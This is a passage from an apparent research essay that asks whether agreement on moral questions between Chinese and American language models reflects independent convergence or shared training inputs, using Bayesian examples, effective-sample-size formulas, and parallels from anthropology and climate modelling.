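Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that capable models converge independently on a certain value. If they do, a Chinese and an American model will agree about it 90% of the time. If they don't, the two will still agree 20% of the time by chance. All the figures in this calculation are invented. After seeing the models agree, this person should believe in convergence with probability

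0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

Now suppose that shared inputs force the models to agree in 70% of cases, whether or not capable models converge. In the other 30% the models behave as before, so the chances of agreement become

if models converge: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97

if they don't: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

Agreement is now likely either way, and it raises belief in convergence only to

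0.3 × 0.97 / (0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.76) = 0.291 / 0.823 ≈ 0.35

| Cases in which shared inputs force agreement | Belief in convergence after agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.32 |

Even when shared inputs force agreement in just 30% of cases, agreement raises belief in convergence only half as much as it would without them. Shared inputs make agreement less informative, but they don't turn it into evidence against convergence, because belief never falls below its starting value of 0.30.

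Disagreement between the models is equally strong evidence against convergence however much the developers share. Without shared inputs, the models disagree 10% of the time if they converge and 80% of the time if they don't. If shared inputs force agreement in 70% of cases, these chances fall to 3% and 24%. The ratio is one to eight in both cases, so a disagreement lowers belief in convergence from 0.30 to about 0.05 either way.

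This result holds only if shared inputs push models only towards agreement and do so equally often whether or not models converge, and if nothing else drives the models apart. The last condition fails on Chinese politics. If there were no shared inputs, but one developer deliberately trained its model to take the opposite position in half of all cases, the chance of disagreement would be 55% if models converge and 90% if they don't. A disagreement would then lower belief in convergence only to about 0.21. Disagreement about casual sex would therefore be more informative than disagreement about Taiwan, because no developer is known to have trained its model to disagree about casual sex.

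Nobody knows how close 70% is to the true figure, which surely varies by subject. It might be high for the wording of refusals, which companies have copied from each other's documents, and much lower for questions that rarely come up in training texts.

### Why twenty models may count as fewer than two

Testing more models seems a natural way to make up for weak evidence, but it helps only if the new models are reasonably independent of the old ones. The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would carry as much evidence as a given set of correlated ones. For n models, each correlated with every other at r, it is

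effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Twenty models with r = 0.6 count as 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes equally correlated models by splitting each one's tendency to make an error into a common part and a part of its own:

Z = √r · U + √(1 − r) · ξ

where U is the same for every model and ξ is independent noise. With r = 0.6, the common part supplies 60% of the variance. Averaging twenty models shrinks the noise from 0.4 to 0.02 but leaves the common 0.6 untouched, for a total of 0.62. A single model has a variance of 1, and 1 / 0.62 is again about 1.6. However many models one adds, the effective number can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Another hundred models would raise it only from 1.61 to 1.66.

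No one has conclusively measured r for the moral answers, but some measurements of errors come close to 0.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 estimates counted as only 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models correlated at only 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4.

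Models descended from the same model add even less. Suppose a study has one American and one Chinese model, correlated at 0.6, which count as 1.25 independent models. It then adds nine adaptations of the Chinese model, which correlate at 0.95 with it and with each other. If all eleven get equal weight, the effective number falls to about 1.12, because the Chinese family now has ten-elevenths of the weight. With the best possible weights, it rises only to 1.27. Begin and colleagues found much the same with copies of one Llama model. Going from 5 copies to 40 raised the effective number from 1.41 to 1.48, and the group never answered questions more accurately than a single copy.

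The earlier probability calculation gives a similar result. Without shared inputs, agreement from a second Chinese model would raise belief in convergence from 0.66 to 0.90. If one shared input forces either both Chinese models to agree or neither, the second model's agreement would raise belief only from 0.354 to 0.362.

The correlation r has to come from the models' errors, from known links between the models, or from experiments. The correlation between their moral answers can't serve as r, because independent convergence would make it high too. Using it would discount the evidence for convergence most heavily when the models converged most.

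Low correlation between models isn't always useful either, since it may come from noise. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on one test. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only the GPT, Claude and Grok judges. Adding models that answer at random to a moral survey would likewise make the sample look more independent without making it more informative.

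### Related societies and related climate models

Anthropologists met this difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across many societies to the anthropological institute in London. They now call it Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience and whose *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* was printed in 1889. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) explain in *Parasites and politics* that customs several societies took from one source are copies of the original, not separate results of whatever is supposed to produce such customs.

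*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) shows that treating related nations as independent can be badly misleading. Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar customs from a common Polynesian population. In simulations where two traits had no effect on each other but neighbouring nations strongly resembled one another, ordinary regressions found a relationship in up to 77% of datasets, when the rate should have been 5%. Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published cross-national relationships, and half of the results were compatible with no association after controlling for geography and language.

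Choosing a varied sample doesn't make the cases in it independent. Anthropologists compiled a standard list of 186 cultures, chosen to avoid close relatives, but Bromham and colleagues point out that the Pacific cultures on it still resemble each other more than they resemble Turkish or Armenian culture. A survey with one model from each company would have the same weakness if several of the companies had trained their models on ChatGPT's output.

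Bromham and colleagues also argue that it isn't cautious to leave out relatedness just because it isn't known exactly. Doing so assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. For language models, it would mean assuming that Composer 2 is no more likely to resemble Kimi K2.5, whose weights Cursor started from, than to resemble GPT-4. Even a rough record of which models came from which would be better than leaving relatedness out.

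One of their remedies, which would suit models particularly well, is to compare pairs whose members are more closely related to each other than to anything else in the sample. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 could form one pair, and Qwen and an American adaptation of it another. If American post-training moved the answers in the same direction in every pair, the common ancestry within each pair could not explain the movement.

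Family trees fit language models imperfectly, though, because a model can have several parents, as the small R1 models that DeepSeek built on Llama do. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that languages, similarly, can resemble each other through shared ancestry or contact between their speakers. Distillation is like contact because it can make two models alike even when neither descends from the other's weights.

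Climate models are a closer parallel because they are also large programs that rival groups build with borrowed parts. *Climate model genealogy* (2013), by Reto Knutti and colleagues, found that most models in a new generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler compared the errors of 24 models and found that together they were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent models. Adding another model would have increased the information by about 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

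Those figures leave out the error pattern shared by all the models, which Pennell and Reichler subtracted before making the comparison. When they left it in, one of their two methods gave an effective number of only three or four. For Chinese and American models, the dispute is about the equivalent of that shared pattern, so subtracting it would remove the evidence for convergence along with the effect of any common source.

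Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that good climate models should agree wherever observations firmly establish how a process works. Independence matters for the processes that observations leave open. They also describe a study in which sharing even one component, such as an ocean model, made two climate models' results measurably closer.

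*Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces 167 climate models to 12 main families and proposes weighting models by family to avoid counting related ones several times. Researchers who survey language models could do the same, so that ten adaptations of Qwen would together count as one model.

Climate scientists can compare their models with measured temperatures and see which errors the models share. No such record exists for moral questions like euthanasia, so weighting language models by family can stop one lineage from dominating a moral survey, but it can't show why separate families agree. Researchers can, however, retrain a small language model without one of its inputs, an experiment that nobody can run on the history of Polynesia by removing one custom.

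### Evidence that rules out a rival

The argument for convergence fails if agreement between models counts as evidence only when the models are fully independent. Philosophers have debated the same question about scientific models that agree despite having different simplifications. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticises a well-known defence of treating such agreement as evidence, because the defence relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that the models cannot have.

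Winsberg, in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, proposes a different standard, under which lines of evidence add up whenever each one rules out a plausible alternative explanation, even if they have much in common. On this view, one should ask which explanation each new model's agreement rules out. Agreement from another adaptation of Qwen rules out almost nothing. Baichuan2 predates the alleged distillation campaigns, so its agreement rules out the idea that they are the only reason Chinese models lean towards American answers, even though it shares its transformer design and probably much of its web text with the other models.

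This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all the agreement because the models are related. But ruling out one explanation makes all the remaining ones more likely, not just convergence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives convergence and shared training text a probability of 35% each, copying 20% and an artefact of the test 10%. If new evidence ruled out copying and didn't bear on the other explanations, convergence and shared text would both rise to about 44%. Convergence would become the more likely of the two only with evidence against shared text, such as agreement between models that had never learned from the same documents.

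### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table gives four tests on which the two explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Prediction of independent convergence | Prediction of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| Control for models' family trees | Distantly related models still agree | Agreement falls as models become more distantly related |
| Train with one input removed | Agreement stays about the same | Agreement falls on the subjects that the input covers |
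| Train only on text from before chatbots | Chinese and American versions still agree | Agreement falls, if chatbots' answers were the source |
| Ask questions on which the shared sources disagree | Models agree whichever source they learned from | Each model follows the source it learned from |

**Family trees.** Developers often don't disclose what they built on, but models' outputs can reveal some of it. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They cut off lines of mathematics or code partway through, have each model continue each of 128 such openings 32 times, and compare the first four characters of the continuations. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation a for opening g in two models, their similarity is

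S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

with each sum running over all openings and continuations, and the distance between the models is −log S. Suppose that, for one opening, a model writes "sum" 80% of the time and "product" 20% of the time. A model that splits 60/40 has a similarity of 0.94 with it and a distance of 0.06. For a model that splits 10/90, the similarity is 0.35 and the distance 1.06.

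The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models descended from Mistral's, and it sorted most of 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. It also found short distances between several older models from different developers that had trained on versions of Common Crawl, so the distances can reflect shared text as well as shared weights. They are less reliable for models like Claude that outsiders can reach only through a chat interface, because the interface adds hidden text at the start.

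Yax and colleagues used the distances to predict scores on tests of ability, not moral answers. To study values, researchers could measure how closely each pair of models agrees on the moral surveys, then check whether distance predicts this agreement after adjusting for capability and country. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports a similar test for errors. To estimate how much two models' answers to open-ended requests had in common, the researchers measured how much better the answers compressed together than separately, since a compression program saves space when texts repeat the same patterns. Among 38 models, pairs whose answers had less in common also tended to share fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability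 and similarity in meaning.

Thirty-eight models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Tieman and Markou therefore estimated their margin of error by resampling whole models instead of pairs, and a study of moral values should do the same.

Distances between models based on their moral answers would be useless as a control, because independent convergence would shrink them too. Distances based on mathematics or code are safer, but they may still shrink as models become more capable. Known facts about which models descend from which would be a better control wherever developers publish them.

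Small experiments have changed the starting model, the fine-tuning data or the preference data while keeping the rest fixed, and each of the three can affect a model's values. To test whether a shared input contributes to agreement between Chinese and American models, researchers would need to remove it from a model of each kind and see whether the two models' values then differ more.

If the models stayed just as close after a shared input was removed, that input could still have contributed to their agreement, because another input may teach the same view. Suppose a Qwen and a Llama model both learn tolerance of divorce from two sources, English web pages and Claude's advice. Removing either source might change nothing, while removing both might end the agreement. The experiment therefore needs four versions of each model, trained with both sources, only the web pages, only the advice,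 and neither.

Experiments on errors suggest that results may also depend on the training method. Begin and colleagues found that DPO made repeated runs of a model much more alike in their errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three models as judges with GRPO, and the average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But they trained for only 100 steps on about 200 pairs of answers, so longer training might have a different effect.

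Researchers could pretrain a Chinese and an American model only on text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then fine-tune both on human-written examples. If the two models agreed as closely as today's do, American chatbots could not have caused their agreement. Baichuan2 comes close to meeting these conditions, though its developer may have fine-tuned it on GPT's answers.

Two models can share sources even if all their training text is old. Chinese and American developers were already collecting many of the same English web pages in 2021, so agreement in this test could still come from ordinary human writing. A stronger version would also separate the two models' texts by language and remove translations of the same works. Even then, the texts would not be fully independent, whatever the cut-off date, because Chinese and English writers have long influenced each other.

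Most moral surveys use questions on which English web text, American chatbots and American annotators may all lean the same way. Questions on which these sources disagree would be more useful. If web text mostly favoured one side and a preference dataset the other, models that got their values from these sources should lean towards whichever influenced them more, while models that converged independently should give the same answer even if they were trained on different mixtures.

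Liu and colleagues came close to this test when they gave models mixtures of opposed opinions. The models largely followed the mixture, as the common-source explanation predicts. But the questions were ones that divide Americans, and someone who argues for convergence need not expect capable models to agree on those. The same experiment would be a fairer test with questions about cruelty or honesty.

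Researchers could also test this without training a model. They could find 60 moral questions on which GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 give opposite answers, then count how often DeepSeek-V3's answer matches each model's. If DeepSeek-V3 had no special link to either, it should match GPT-4o about 30 times. If the questions were unrelated to one another, 45 matches would be almost four standard deviations above 30 and would suggest a link with OpenAI's models. A result near 30 would be evidence that GPT-4o is not DeepSeek-V3's main source of values, though the two models could still have learned from the same web pages.
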